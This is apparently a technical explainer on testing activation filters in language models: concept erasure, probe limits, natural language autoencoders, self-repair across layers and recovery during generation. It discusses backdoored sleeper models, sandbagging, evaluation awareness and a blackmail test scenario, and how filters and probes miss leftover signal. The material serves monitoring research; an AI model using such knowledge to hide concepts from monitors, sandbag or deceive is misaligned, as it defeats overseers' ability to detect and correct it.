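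The second step can catch the failure in the earlier two-number example, where $x_1 = c + n$ and $x_2 = n$, with $c$ the concept and $n$ unrelated variation. Ablating the best probe's direction left both numbers at $n + c/2$. Suppose $c$ is $+1$ for harmful prompts and $-1$ for an equal number of harmless ones, and $n$ is normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The old probe was always right before the ablation and now always outputs zero. A fresh probe that uses only the first number is still right 69% of the time, so the filter weakened the concept without removing it.

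### Erasing everything a linear probe can find

The obvious remedy is to ablate the fresh probe's direction too, and repeat. *Null It Out* (Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues, 2020) does this with a method called iterative nullspace projection. A classifier's nullspace is the set of activations for which it outputs zero. In each round, the method trains a linear classifier, projects the activations onto its nullspace and trains another classifier on the result. It stops when no new classifier does better than always guessing the most common class.

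However, each round deletes at least one direction, along with anything else stored there. In the two-number example, the second round deletes $(1, 1)$, the only direction left, so the unrelated variation disappears with the concept.

Choosing the direction differently can avoid this. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) reports that projecting out one direction, the difference between the class means, hid gender in word embeddings from linear classifiers about as well as 35 rounds of the iterative method, and disturbed the other relationships between words less.

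*LEACE* (2023) explains why the means matter. It proves that no linear classifier can achieve a lower average loss than the best constant guess, under any convex loss, if and only if every class has the same mean activation. Convex losses include the one used earlier to train probes.

If all the class means are equal, no linear classifier can achieve a lower average convex loss than the best constant guess. A linear classifier's average score over a class equals its score at the class mean, and with a convex loss, the average loss over the class is at least as large as the loss at that average score. Giving every example the score at the shared mean would therefore do no worse. Conversely, if the means differ, a classifier can improve on the best constant guess by adding a small weight in the direction of the difference.

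The paper then derives the smallest linear edit that makes the means equal. For a concept with two classes, its formula reduces to

$$h' = h - \frac{w \cdot (h - \mu)}{w \cdot \delta}\,\delta, \qquad w = \Sigma^{-1}\delta$$

where $\delta$ is the difference between the class means, $\mu$ is the overall mean, and $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix, which records how the activation's numbers vary together. The edit uses two directions. It measures the concept along $w$, which is a good direction for detection, and subtracts it along $\delta$. In the example, it measures $c$ as $x_1 - x_2$ and takes it out of the first number alone.

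| Edit | Activation afterwards | Accuracy of a fresh linear probe |
|---|---|---|
| None | $(c + n,\ n)$ | 100% |
| Project out the first probe's direction | $(n + c/2,\ n + c/2)$ | 69% |
| Second round of nullspace projection | $(0,\ 0)$ | 50% |
| Project out the difference in means | $(0,\ n)$ | 50% |
| LEACE | $(n,\ n)$ | 50% |

The last three edits all defeat the fresh probe, but only LEACE keeps the unrelated variation in both numbers.

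The difference in the number of dimensions removed is larger in a real model. *LEACE* compares the two methods on BERT, an older language model, by erasing information about parts of speech such as noun and verb. The LEACE method removed 17 dimensions. Twenty rounds of nullspace projection removed 360, and a classifier could still do better than guessing the most common part of speech.

The guarantee covers only the examples used to compute the edit. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out that a newly trained linear probe has to fail on those examples, so its failure provides no evidence about new data. The paper studies the activations of image models, but the same holds for language models. On new examples the class means are only approximately equal, so the second step of the test needs separate data.

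### What a linear probe can't see

Information that distinguishes two classes can remain even when their means are equal. Suppose activations in class A are at $(1, 1)$ and $(-1, -1)$, and those in class B are at $(1, -1)$ and $(-1, 1)$. Both classes have a mean of $(0, 0)$, so LEACE has nothing to remove. A trained linear probe gives every point a 50% probability of being in class A. Yet the product $x_1 x_2$ is $1$ for every point in class A and $-1$ for every point in class B, so it separates the classes perfectly.

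(A line drawn by hand can put three of the four points on the correct side. The theorem concerns the loss that training minimises, not the number of correct answers, so a developer should not treat it as a limit on accuracy.)

A language model could use this information, because its MLPs are nonlinear. Two neurons that output their input when it is positive and zero otherwise are enough:

$$\max(x_1 + x_2,\, 0) + \max(-x_1 - x_2,\, 0) = \begin{cases} 2 & \text{class A} \\ 0 & \text{class B} \end{cases}$$

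Something similar happened with real data when Ravfogel and colleagues ran 35 rounds of nullspace projection on word embeddings to remove information about whether a word was associated with men or women. A linear classifier's accuracy fell from 100% to 49.3%, but a network with a single hidden layer still recovered the association 85.0% of the time. A developer who used only the linear classifier would have reported that the information was gone.

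Even a nonlinear probe can miss information that is spread over several tokens. If $x_1$ is stored at one token and $x_2$ at another, no probe that reads a single token can do better than guessing, because each number is $+1$ half the time in both classes. Attention can still combine the two at a later token, which is a reason to probe combinations of tokens as well as each token separately.

Information can also survive within groups while disappearing overall. Suppose 80% of harmful prompts are about code, compared with 20% of harmless ones, and an activation contains this number after an edit:

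| | Harmful | Harmless |
|---|---|---|
| About code | 0.4 | 1 |
| About something else | −0.6 | 0 |
| Average over all prompts | 0.2 | 0.2 |

The averages match, so a linear probe trained on all prompts fails. But anything that also has access to whether the prompt is about code can tell harmful from harmless every time. He and colleagues prove that this is unavoidable for a linear signal. If a concept is statistically associated with a task, no edit can equalise the concept's class means both overall and within each task group while the task groups still have different means. After applying LEACE to photographs of faces, they found leakage within groups in all four image models they tested.

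Information that a linear classifier can't detect in a dataset as a whole may still be detectable within parts of it, and can affect later decisions. *LEACE* reports an experiment that erased gender from BERT's representations of short biographies, then used a classifier to predict each person's profession. The gap between how often it correctly identified men's and women's professions fell from 0.198 to 0.084. When the researchers retrained the classifier on the edited representations, the gap rose to 0.158, although no linear classifier should have been able to detect gender in the edited training data as a whole. A developer should therefore train new probes within each important kind of prompt as well as on the full mixture.

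No set of probes can prove that the flagged information is gone. *LEACE* notes that information could in principle be encrypted within an activation, so that no practical classifier could read it. If a probe fails to find the information, that is evidence only that probes of that kind, trained on that much data, can't find it.

### Whether the model uses what is left

A fresh probe's success doesn't mean that a filter has failed, because an activation can contain information that later layers ignore, as in the bracket-matching models described earlier. *LEACE* reports a milder case in BERT. Linear probes read parts of speech best in the earlier layers, but erasing that information did the most damage at layer 11, near the end. A developer who used probes to choose where to intervene would have chosen the wrong layers.

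So the test also needs to measure behaviour. For a filter against deceptive replies, it could compare how often the model deceives with and without the filter on the same prompts. If a newly trained probe still finds deception but the model has stopped deceiving, the model may not be using the leftover information, or may use it only in situations the prompts don't cover.

*LEACE*, for example, describes an experiment in which researchers erased part-of-speech information before every layer of several language models. They computed the edits in order from the first layer, because each edit changes the activations that later layers receive. They then measured how well the models predicted ordinary text, in bits per byte, where lower is better. For comparison, they also tested random edits that removed the same number of directions, and SAL, an older method that also hides a concept from linear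 probes but doesn't adjust for correlations between the activation's numbers.

| Model | No edit | Random edit | LEACE | SAL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 0.69 | 0.69 | 1.73 | 3.24 |
| LLaMA 30B | 0.62 | 0.62 | 1.96 | 3.16 |
| Pythia 12B | 0.62 | 0.63 | 3.20 | 4.69 |

The random edits had almost no effect, while erasing part-of-speech information did a lot of damage, so these models probably rely heavily on it. But SAL did far more damage than LEACE while targeting the same concept, so the extra damage must come from other things that SAL removed. Someone who had used only SAL would have overestimated how much the models depend on part-of-speech information, and LEACE may still overestimate it somewhat.

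The random edits removed as many directions as the filter did, but this is a weaker control than matching the size of the filter's change. In an activation of 4,096 numbers, a random direction holds on average 1/4,096 of the squared length, so removing 20 of them reduces the squared length by only about 0.5%. A direction that carries a real concept may hold far more. To match the size, the developer can measure how far the filter moves each activation and move the original activation equally far in a random direction.

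Comparing the real direction with one random direction isn't enough, because some random directions will change the behaviour by luck. The developer can draw many and count how many have at least as large an effect as the real one. With 24 random directions, the real direction must have a larger effect than all of them to meet the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance, because it would rank first among the 25 by luck 4% of the time.

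### A second reader that writes in words

A fresh probe still depends on the developer's labels, so it may miss the same things the original missed. Natural language autoencoders, which Anthropic researchers introduced in May 2026, offer a check that needs no labels for the flagged state. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) start with two copies of the model they want to study. The first, the verbalizer, receives an activation and writes a description of it. The second, the reconstructor, tries to reproduce the activation from the description alone.

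They train the two together to make the reconstruction $\hat h$ as close as possible to $h$, and score the result by the share of variation it explains:

$$1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \hat h \rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \bar h \rVert^2}$$

Here $\bar h$ is the average activation. A score of 0 is no better than always guessing the average, and a score of 1 is perfect. The autoencoders in the study reached 0.6 to 0.8.

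To see whether the descriptions reflect evaluation awareness, the researchers took 50 random tokens from each of Claude Opus 4.6's responses and had a language model check the descriptions at those tokens for any reference to a test. They flagged a response if even one description contained one. They flagged 2 of 50 ordinary coding sessions, both about designing evaluations. They also flagged more than 5% of responses on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on 7 of those 10, Claude Opus 4.6 never wrote that it was in a test.

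In the next experiment, which is close to a test of a filter, the researchers steered Opus 4.6 towards and away from evaluation awareness. The share of flagged responses rose and fell as expected on all six evaluations. This is encouraging, but steering changes the same activations that the verbalizer reads, so the result shows that the two methods agree about the direction, not that the model's belief changed. The researchers got more independent evidence by rewriting the prompts of eleven evaluations to be more realistic, without steering the activations. The share of flagged responses never rose and often fell, though several of the differences were small enough to be chance.

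A description that doesn't mention tests is weak evidence that the model is no longer aware of being tested. In a blackmail scenario, the descriptions showed this awareness in fewer responses than the model's own writing did. One reason is that the method sampled only 50 tokens from a response several thousand tokens long. But even the descriptions for tokens next to the model's statement that it was in a test showed no sign of awareness. The reconstructions also miss between 20 and 40% of the variation in activations, and the missing part could contain a concept. A model may also be unable to put some information into words. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues give the example of a backdoor's trigger, which a model may be unable to name even when other tools can detect it.

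A description that does mention a test can also mislead. The verbalizer often invents details, such as quotations that never appeared in the text, and general themes that recur over several tokens are more reliable than specific claims. Because the verbalizer is a full language model, it can also draw its own conclusions. If a filter removes the idea of a test but leaves the idea of a multiple-choice chemistry question, the verbalizer might infer that the question comes from a test. The readings aren't calibrated either, so flagging 20% of responses doesn't mean that the model believes it is in a test 20% of the time.

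The autoencoder learned from unedited activations, so before relying on it, a developer should check that it correctly describes what remains of a filtered one. Each description takes about 500 tokens to write, so describing the activation at every token is impractical for texts longer than about 10,000 tokens. The autoencoder is better suited to suggesting where a filter may have failed than to confirming that the filter worked.

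### Directions that detect without controlling

Two experiments from 2026 show how much the controls matter. In *Ghost Hunt* (November), Harabor, Ye and colleagues tried to switch off backdoors by steering. A backdoor is a behaviour that someone has trained into a model to appear only when the input contains a trigger, as with the sleeper agent described earlier. They were concerned about the more than 9,000 models on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, with "abliterated" in their names, which means that someone has removed the refusal direction. Most come from individuals, and a user would have trouble telling whether the person who removed the refusals also added a backdoor.

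Researchers tested 16 backdoored models with up to 8 billion weights. They computed a steering direction from the six questions Anthropic had used to build a probe for its sleeper agents. That probe had been almost perfect at detection, but steering along this direction worked no better than steering along random ones. No single steering intervention switched off the backdoor in every model of a family without breaking the models. A direction computed from the trigger worked better, but someone who has downloaded a suspicious model doesn't know the trigger.

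One possible reason for the failure is that the same questions may capture less in models that other people trained. Anthropic had warned that the signal its probe detected might be strong partly because of how the company inserted its backdoors. Another possibility is that the direction reflects the backdoor without controlling it.

Harabor and colleagues also found that multiple-choice tests can miss the damage that steering does to written answers. A model can still rank the right letter first even when it can no longer write a coherent paragraph. A developer who used only these tests would conclude that the filter was harmless.

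In the other experiment, an independent researcher measured detection and control separately, testing whether a direction for evaluation awareness in Llama 3.1 8B also controls sandbagging. The researcher preregistered the study, fixing the criteria for success before seeing the relevant results. The direction was the difference in mean activations between prompts that presented a question as a test and prompts that presented it as ordinary use. Each question appeared in both benchmark style and natural language, so that the direction couldn't simply encode the style.

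On the phrasings used to compute it, the direction did best at layer 24, with a nearly perfect ranking score of about 0.99. On new phrasings, layer 24 was the worst layer. Its score fell to 0.64, about the same as for controls such as random directions and prompt length. Layer 12 scored 0.90 on new phrasings, and the preregistered rule selected it for the main test.

The researcher then told the model to underperform on 300 multiple-choice questions and steered it at nine strengths. Accuracy differed by 1.8 percentage points between the two extreme strengths, well short of the preregistered minimum of 5. About a fifth of 24 random directions of the same size changed accuracy at least as much. Steering at layer 24 changed accuracy by 11.3 points, but in the wrong direction and by no more than random steering did. Without controls, that change might have looked like a success.

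The direction also did not show which questions the model would deliberately get wrong. The researcher used 153 questions that the model could answer when it tried, and it failed 100 of them when told to underperform. The probe's ranking score for identifying those 100 was between 0.42 and 0.55 at every layer tested, where 0.5 is chance. Unreliable labels may partly explain this result. A second way of identifying sandbagging, which adds small random changes to the model's weights and checks whether its accuracy recovers, agreed with the first on only 82 of the 153 questions.

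The steering result is weaker evidence than the detection result. Even at the highest strength tested, steering barely changed the model's predictions on harmless prompts, so a stronger edit might have affected sandbagging. The study also covered only one small model, which was following an instruction to underperform. A model that chose to underperform because it recognised that it was being tested might depend much more on that recognition.

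## How later layers respond when a signal is removed

After a filter edits one layer, later layers can change their outputs and partly restore the model's original answer. Researchers came across this self-repair while working out which parts of a small model do a simple task, and they still disagree about what causes it.

### Backup heads and the Hydra effect

Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, studied how GPT-2 small, a 12-layer model, completes sentences in which one of two people gives something to the other. An example is "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", which should end with "Mary". The model scores the right name above the wrong one in 99.3% of such sentences. The researchers traced most of this behavior to 26 attention heads. Three of these heads, called "name movers", carry out the final step by attending to Mary's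 name earlier in the sentence and copying it to the output.

Wang and colleagues removed the three heads that seemed to do the copying by replacing each head's output with its average over sentences containing other names, which deletes the information about this particular name. The margin between the right name's score and the wrong name's fell by only 5%, because other heads made up for the loss. The researchers called the eight most influential of these backup name movers. Before the removal, four of the eight had behaved much like name movers, while two had mostly copied the wrong name.

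Researchers had suspected that later layers compensate for a removed signal because of dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of a network so that it learns to work without them. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) showed that dropout isn't necessary, because they found the same behaviour in a Google DeepMind model with 7 billion weights that was trained without it. They gave the model 1,209 prompts that called for a fact, and replaced the output of one layer at a time with its output on other prompts. When they did this to attention layers in the middle of the model, changes in later layers made up for about 70% of the resulting drop in the top answer's score.

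The recovery sometimes came from a later attention layer that contributed more than before, and sometimes from late MLPs that normally lower the top answer's score but now lowered it less. The MLP effect became more important with depth, and by layer 23 of 32 it accounted for nearly all of the response.

McGrath and colleagues used two tiny models to show two ways an output can stay the same after an ablation. In both, an early part contributes $x$ and a later part adds something to it. Suppose $x$ is 4. In the first model, the later part always adds $-x$, so the output is $4 - 4 = 0$ before the early part is ablated and $0 - 0 = 0$ after. In the second, the later part adds nothing while $x$ is intact and adds 4 when $x$ is missing, so the output is 4 both times. Only the second model has a backup that starts working when the early part is removed. Much of the later argument is about how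 many components in real models act as backups in this way.

### Several causes at once

*Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) explains part of the recovery in GPT-2 small without relying on a spare part that takes over. One attention head in layer 10 lowers the score of a word that earlier layers predict if the word has already appeared in the text. After "All's fair in love and", the earlier layers favour "love" again, and the head lowers its score, which makes "war" more likely. In the sentences about Mary and John, the same head lowers the score of "Mary" because the name movers are predicting it. Removing the name movers reduces that score, but the head then suppresses "Mary" less, which offsets part of the drop.

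This head and a similar one in layer 11 accounted for 39% of the self-repair in that task. The backup heads instead attend less to a name while the name movers are copying it. When the name movers stop, the backup heads attend to the name more and copy it themselves.

All this evidence came from narrow tasks. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, ablated single attention heads on ordinary text in several families of models. They compared how far the right token's score fell with how far it should have fallen. The final stream is a sum, so each head adds a definite amount to a token's score, called its direct effect, provided that the model's final rescaling stays fixed. Self-repair is then

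$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\,\text{score} - \Delta\,\text{direct effect}$$

If a head adds 0.5 to the score but ablating it lowers the score by only 0.2, the self-repair is $-0.2 - (-0.5) = 0.3$.

Many heads in later layers showed self-repair on average, but the amount for a single head varied widely from one token to the next. Sometimes the repair exceeded the head's original effect, so the model did better with the head ablated. Rushing and Nanda thought a single explanation was unlikely and identified two contributing causes.

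One form of compensation is a side effect of rescaling. Before a model computes its final scores, it divides the residual stream by a measure of the stream's overall size. Ablating a head usually makes the stream smaller, so the division enlarges everything that remains. Suppose the right token scores 15, the head supplies 0.5 of that, and the ablation enlarges the rest by 2%. The new score is $1.02 \times 14.5 = 14.79$, a drop of 0.21 instead of 0.5, even though no later component behaves differently. By a rough estimate, this rescaling made up for about 30% of a head's direct effect.

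The other cause of this repair is that a few neurons partly cancel what a head contributes. If a head adds 1.0 to a score and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7, ablating the head also removes the subtraction, so the score falls by only 0.3. In Llama-7B, a single neuron out of 11,008 in the last layer often made up for at least a tenth of the ablated head's effect, but which neuron did so depended on the prompt. In a smaller model, no neuron was among the ten most important for repair on more than 16% of tokens.

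Rushing and Nanda also gave a possible reason for real backups, the iterative inference hypothesis. It proposes that several heads can do the same job, and that something in the stream indicates when the job still needs doing. The earliest of those heads would do it and change the stream so that the others stay inactive. If that head failed, the indication would remain and a later head would respond to it. In support of this, backup heads in GPT-2 small began copying names when the researchers gave them the stream that the name movers normally read. However, some basic heads, such as those that attend to the previous token, don't seem to have replacements.

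A filter that deletes the result of a step but leaves whatever triggered that step may cause a later component to produce the result again.

### A dose scale for ablations

*Every Ablation Is a Dose*, from October 2026, argues that self-repair has one main cause, which is present before any ablation. The experiments used four models with 7 to 9 billion weights, from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral families. Each model read a statement and answered true or false. Every true statement had a false partner that differed in a single fact, and the researchers kept only the pairs the model judged correctly.

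The researchers searched the weights for components that promote or suppress words related to truth and falsity. In each model, one or two neurons accounted for much of the true-or-false judgment. When the researchers set these core neurons to the values they had on the partner statement, the model's preference for the right answer fell by 53 to 57%.

Next they varied the core's signal gradually. Let $m$ be the midpoint between a core neuron's activations on the two statements, and $\Delta$ its activation on the partner minus its activation on the current statement. The researchers set the neuron to

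$$a(\lambda) = m - \frac{\lambda}{2}\Delta$$

where $\lambda$ is the dose. At a dose of 1 the neuron has its normal value. At 0 it sits halfway between the two statements and no longer distinguishes true from false. At −1 it has the value that belongs to the opposite answer.

An ordinary ablation sets the neuron to some value $v$, which corresponds to a dose of

$$\lambda(v) = \frac{2(m - v)}{\Delta}$$

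Suppose a core neuron's activation is 6 on a true statement and 2 on its false partner, so that $m$ is 4. Setting the neuron to 4 removes the signal. Setting it to zero, a common way to ablate, instead gives a dose of −2 on the true statement, so the neuron now indicates "false" more strongly than it did on the false statement. On the false statement the dose is +2, which makes the right answer more likely than before. Setting the neuron to zero for every prompt therefore gives different prompts different doses, none of which the experimenter chose.

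At each dose, the researchers measured the contribution of components further along. They gave a component the value it would have had on the partner statement, and recorded how far the preference for the right answer fell. A fall means that the component had been supporting the right answer, and a rise means that it had been opposing it. Between doses of −1 and 1, the contribution $E$ was close to a straight line:

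$$E(\lambda) = \text{own} + \gamma\lambda$$

The slope $\gamma$ measures how strongly the component responds to the core's signal, and "own" is what the component contributes without that signal. For example, a component with own = 0.5 and $\gamma$ = −1.5 contributes 0.5 when the signal is absent, and its contribution falls by 1.5 for each unit of signal.

| Core signal | Dose | Component's contribution |
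|---|---|---|
| Intact | 1 | −1.0 |
| Half removed | 0.5 | −0.25 |
| Removed | 0 | 0.5 |
| Reversed | −1 | 2.0 |

At every dose, the component adds a fixed 0.5 to the support for the right answer and subtracts 1.5 for each unit of core signal. Removing the core signal removes the subtraction, so the component goes from opposing the right answer to supporting it without anything new switching on. If only the intact and ablated models are compared, this change could be mistaken for rerouting, in which the component takes over the core's job.

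The researchers tested 81 components that the core could affect, and 68 had a slope reliably different from zero. Of these, 52 had a negative slope, like the one in the example. The paper calls them counterweights because they push against the core's signal. The other 16, called relays, pass the signal on and weaken when it weakens. The proportions might differ in a broader sample, since the researchers chose components whose weights relate to words about truth.

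Real counterweights often changed less than the one in the example. In each model, the neuron the paper highlights still had a negative fitted contribution at a dose of zero, so it counted against the right answer, though less than before. Gemma's neuron counted toward the right answer by the time the core signal was fully reversed, while Qwen's needed an even stronger reversal.

The total compensation was also modest. Counterweights in the Gemma, Qwen and Mistral models restored about 6 to 11% of the lost preference. In the same models before instruction training, they restored 11 to 27%, so they seem to form in the first stage of training, when a model learns to predict text.

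### How good is the straight line?

The researchers fitted each line to results at doses of 1, 0 and −1, then tested its predictions at 0.5 and −0.5. The median error was 9% of the component's range. A slightly curved line predicted these results better, so the response was smooth and nearly proportional, but not exactly straight. This is good evidence that most of these components have no sharp switch between doses of 1 and −1. Beyond full reversal, the responses levelled off and the formula no longer applied.

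The weights provide some independent support. Components whose inputs lined up more closely with the direction the core writes tended to have larger slopes, with rank correlations of 0.55 to 0.82. The same kind of overlap determined how much signal a later component received in the worked example of projection. However, this alignment predicts only how strongly a component responds, not whether it is a counterweight or a relay.

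The researchers estimated that rescaling explained at most 4.5% of the responses they checked. It can't explain a change from opposing to supporting, because scaling a negative number up or down never makes it positive. Rushing and Nanda's estimate of about 30% doesn't conflict with this, since they removed the output of whole heads, whereas swapping a neuron's value need not make the stream smaller.

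The researchers then returned to the Mary and John example in GPT-2 small. They applied doses to two of the three name movers and measured ten later heads. Seven had a nearly straight response, and all seven were counterweights. Earlier work had classed five of them as backup name movers. The copy-suppression head had the steepest slope, seven times the next largest.

Two of the remaining heads hardly responded. The third had a curved response, apparently because it depended on the copy-suppression head. When the researchers controlled that head too, the response became linear. The result is neat but rests on ten heads in one small model. The main experiments also covered only one task, with the answer read at a single token.

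### Components that matter only after a failure

Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) had described the same heads quite differently in July. In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, they say that ablating the main components can activate dormant backups, and they start with why such backups are hard to find. Suppose two heads can each supply the right name, and the output depends on whichever signal is stronger. Ablating either one alone changes nothing, just as ablating a head with no role changes nothing. Removing the second head does damage only when the first is already gone.

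Their method therefore ablates each candidate twice, once in the intact model and once with the main components already removed. It ranks candidates by how much their effect grows:

$$\text{growth}_u = \mathcal{E}\big(z_{S} - z_{S \cup \{u\}}\big) - \mathcal{E}\big(z_{\varnothing} - z_{\{u\}}\big)$$

Here $u$ is the candidate, $S$ is the set of main components, and $z$ is the model's scores for all tokens after ablating whatever its subscript lists. $\mathcal{E}$ measures the average squared size of a change, with more weight on tokens to which the intact model assigns high probability.

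Gong and colleagues removed all three name movers from GPT-2 small. The method then ranked a known backup head above a random other head 94.1% of the time, compared with 66.5% for the best method that used only the intact model. To check that general damage wasn't responsible, they also removed other sets of three heads, chosen so that losing them harmed the model about as much. The backups then ranked above random heads only about 40% of the time, which is worse than chance, so their extra importance depends on which heads are missing.

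Removing the name movers lowered the margin only from 2.57 to 2.29. The backups' direct contribution rose from 0.57 to 1.68, increasing gradually as the researchers removed one, two and then three name movers. When they removed the name movers but held the backups' outputs at their values in the intact model, the margin fell by another 0.57. This is strong evidence that the change in the backups' outputs accounts for part of the recovery.

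The evidence outside GPT-2 small is weaker. Gong and colleagues compared the method's scores with direct measurements of repair in 12 cases covering four kinds of mechanism. The correlation was positive in 11 of them, but the average was only 0.12. On eight other models, the heads the method chose filled in for a missing part better than random heads did, but they outperformed the next strongest heads of the same type, a more demanding comparison, on only five.

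### Standing opposition or recruitment

The two papers' methods measure different things, and some components would fit both papers' descriptions, even though the descriptions seem to contradict each other. One paper describes dormant heads that take over, and the other attributes the same heads' response to a coupling that was active all along. The table shows how much three invented components contribute to the right answer at three doses. For simplicity, it treats a component's contribution as the effect of ablating it.

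| Component | Intact (dose 1) | Half removed (0.5) | Removed (0) | Growth in squared effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own 0.5, slope −1.5 | −1.0 | −0.25 | 0.5 | −0.75 |
| Own 1.0, slope −1.0 | 0 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| A switch that turns on below a dose of 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

Conditional co-ablation would miss the first component, the one from the earlier example, because its effect shrinks when the core signal disappears. The second component follows the straight line exactly, but its two terms cancel in the intact model, so ablating it there would show no effect. Gong and colleagues' method would correctly rank it highly as a dormant backup, and *Every Ablation Is a Dose* would also be correct to class it as a counterweight.

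The disagreement is over the third component, which looks identical to the second in the intact model and after full removal. The two differ only when half the signal is removed. If most backups are like the second, self-repair releases something that was already there, but if many are like the third, models contain parts that start working only after a failure.

The half-dose results favour a proportional response over a switch for the components tested so far. The gradual rise that Gong and colleagues observed also fits a proportional response, although several switches with different thresholds could produce a similar pattern. Their backup heads together already contributed 0.57 to the margin in the intact model, so as a group they weren't completely inactive before the signal was removed.

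Still, the half-dose tests can't rule out switches elsewhere, and some may well exist where nobody has run such tests. In GPT-2 small, the tests left the third name mover working, so they would have missed a head that responds only when all three fail. In the larger models, the researchers tested only components related to words about truth.

Gong and colleagues also prove that separate measurements of each component in the intact model, such as its activation and the effect of ablating it alone, can fail to distinguish a dormant backup from an irrelevant part. This is consistent with the finding that a model's weights help predict which components respond, because that prediction uses the connection between two components.

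### Layers that correct their neighbours

A third result, from September 2026, concerns cancellation between neighbouring layers without any ablation. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) compared what each layer adds to the stream with what the next layer adds, over about 100,000 tokens. In five of seven open model families (Llama 3, OLMo, Mistral, Gemma and Qwen2), the two contributions tended to point in partly opposite directions. Their cosine similarity averaged about −0.2 and was as low as −0.4 for some pairs of layers.

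If the two contributions are equally large, a similarity of −0.2 means that the second layer cancels a fifth of what the first one wrote. This is much stronger than chance would typically produce, since two random directions in a space of 4,096 dimensions usually have a similarity within about 0.016 of zero. The cancellation occurs mostly between adjacent layers in the first two-thirds of a model. In OLMo models, it was absent early in training and developed gradually.

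To check that one layer was responding to the other, the researchers scaled the first layer's contribution between zero and twice its normal size. The next layer's opposition changed almost in proportion. When they removed the contribution, the next layer in some cases added something in the same direction, partly replacing what was missing. This is similar to the dose result, but for whole layers instead of single neurons.

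The cancellation is selective. Patrawala and colleagues estimated how a layer responds to a small change along each of the strongest directions in the preceding layer's contribution. Many responses were close to −1, meaning the layer cancels the change almost completely. Another group was near +0.5, meaning the layer strengthens the change by half. The researchers suggest that one layer adds several possible features and the next removes those that don't fit the context, but they did not test this directly.

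Correction by later layers may also help explain why steering can require such large pushes. In earlier work by other researchers, effective steering sometimes required a push of up to ten times the highest value a feature naturally reaches. If the next layer cancels 80% of a change along some direction, a developer who wants a lasting change of 1 has to add 5. The correction also began to weaken once the previous layer's contribution exceeded twice its normal size, so a very large push might overwhelm it.

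This is plausible, but nobody in the study steered a model to test whether stronger correction by the next layer requires a larger push. A large push may also be needed because later components read directions that only partly overlap with the chosen one. The suggestion should be easy to test by steering along directions that the next layer corrects and others that it leaves alone.

Cancellation between neighbouring layers can't explain self-repair in general. Patrawala and colleagues found none in Microsoft's Phi models or in GPT-2, where researchers first discovered backup heads, a form of self-repair. They speculate that dropout may explain why both lack this cancellation, which would be surprising because dropout was once suspected of causing self-repair.

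### From ordinary components to filters

In these studies, researchers ablated attention heads, neurons and layers that help a model complete a name, recall a fact, judge a statement or predict ordinary text. None of them tested a safety filter or measured how later layers respond when a direction for harmful intent or evaluation awareness is removed. The results show that a model can partly recover, within a single pass, from losing an important component, so a developer can't assume that a filter's effect at one layer will last to the final layer. They don't show that any particular filter fails in this way, and figures such as the 70% reported for the Hydra effect can't be applied to a filter.

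Later layers could repair a filter's edit either less or more than they repair the ablation of one head. Ablating a head removes only what that head wrote, while a filter that projects a direction out of the stream removes what every earlier component wrote along it, so only later components, or information stored elsewhere, can restore the concept. If the filter repeats the edit at every layer, it also deletes anything that later components write back along that direction, though they may restore the concept along a different one. A model can also have more than one route to the same fact, as in the experiments where it could continue a Spanish passage after losing the ability to name the language.

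The dose formula shows that projection can also change activations so much that the results are hard to interpret. Suppose activations extend 5 units along a flagged direction on harmful prompts and 3 units on matched harmless ones, so the neutral value is 4. Projection sets the extent to zero, which on a harmful prompt is a dose of −4. This is far beyond full reversal, and in the experiments on true and false statements, the effect had already stopped being linear by that point. A recovery there might be self-repair or an erratic response to an activation that the model never normally produces. A cap at 4 would give a dose of 0 on the same prompt, and its effects would be easier to interpret.

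To find out whether a filter causes self-repair, a developer can combine the methods from these studies:

1. Run the same prompts with the filter off, at partial strength and at full strength.
2. At each strength, measure how much every later component contributes to the behaviour the filter is meant to stop.
3. Run the filter at full strength again, but hold the components whose contributions changed at the outputs they had without the filter.
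4. Repeat with an equal number of random components held fixed.

If the behaviour becomes much weaker in the third step but not in the fourth, changes in those components were helping to preserve it. The tests at partial strength then show what kind of repair this is. If the components' contributions change steadily as the edit gets stronger, the developer can use low-strength tests to estimate the effect of a stronger edit. If some components act like switches, low-strength tests could give reassuring results but miss a backup that starts working only at full strength.

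## How a model can recover while it is writing

Self-repair happens within one pass through the layers, while the model computes a single token. A reply of 500 tokens takes about 500 passes, which gives a suppressed state more chances to return. In each new pass, the model can recover the state from the stored keys and values of earlier tokens, or from the words it has already written.

### A filter that starts at token 40

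Suppose someone asks an assistant to tell a customer, Priya, that her refund has gone out, although it hasn't. The request is 28 tokens long, and the first 11 tokens of the reply are "Hi Priya, your refund went out on Monday,". The detector's score passes its threshold only at token 40. From then on, the filter removes the flagged direction at layer 30 from every new token, but it leaves tokens 1 to 39 unchanged.

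At token 41, the filter sets the reading at layer 30 to zero, as intended. An attention head at layer 35 then uses the stored keys and values of earlier tokens. Suppose it gives 30% of its weight to tokens whose values extend 4 units along the flagged direction, and the rest to tokens whose values have no component along it. The head then adds 0.3 × 4 = 1.2 units along that direction to the stream after the filter has acted.

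The untouched tokens matter less as the reply gets longer. If the head spread its attention evenly, they would receive 95% of it at token 41 and 10% at token 390. But real heads often concentrate on a few tokens, so the request can keep its influence throughout a long reply.

The developer could run the first 39 tokens through the model again with the filter on, which would replace their stored states, but this would not change the text. The reply would still begin by telling Priya that her refund went out on Monday. The model might then add "so you should have it by Thursday" because that follows, with no plan to deceive anyone. Priya would still be misled, even though the suppression had worked on the model's internal state.

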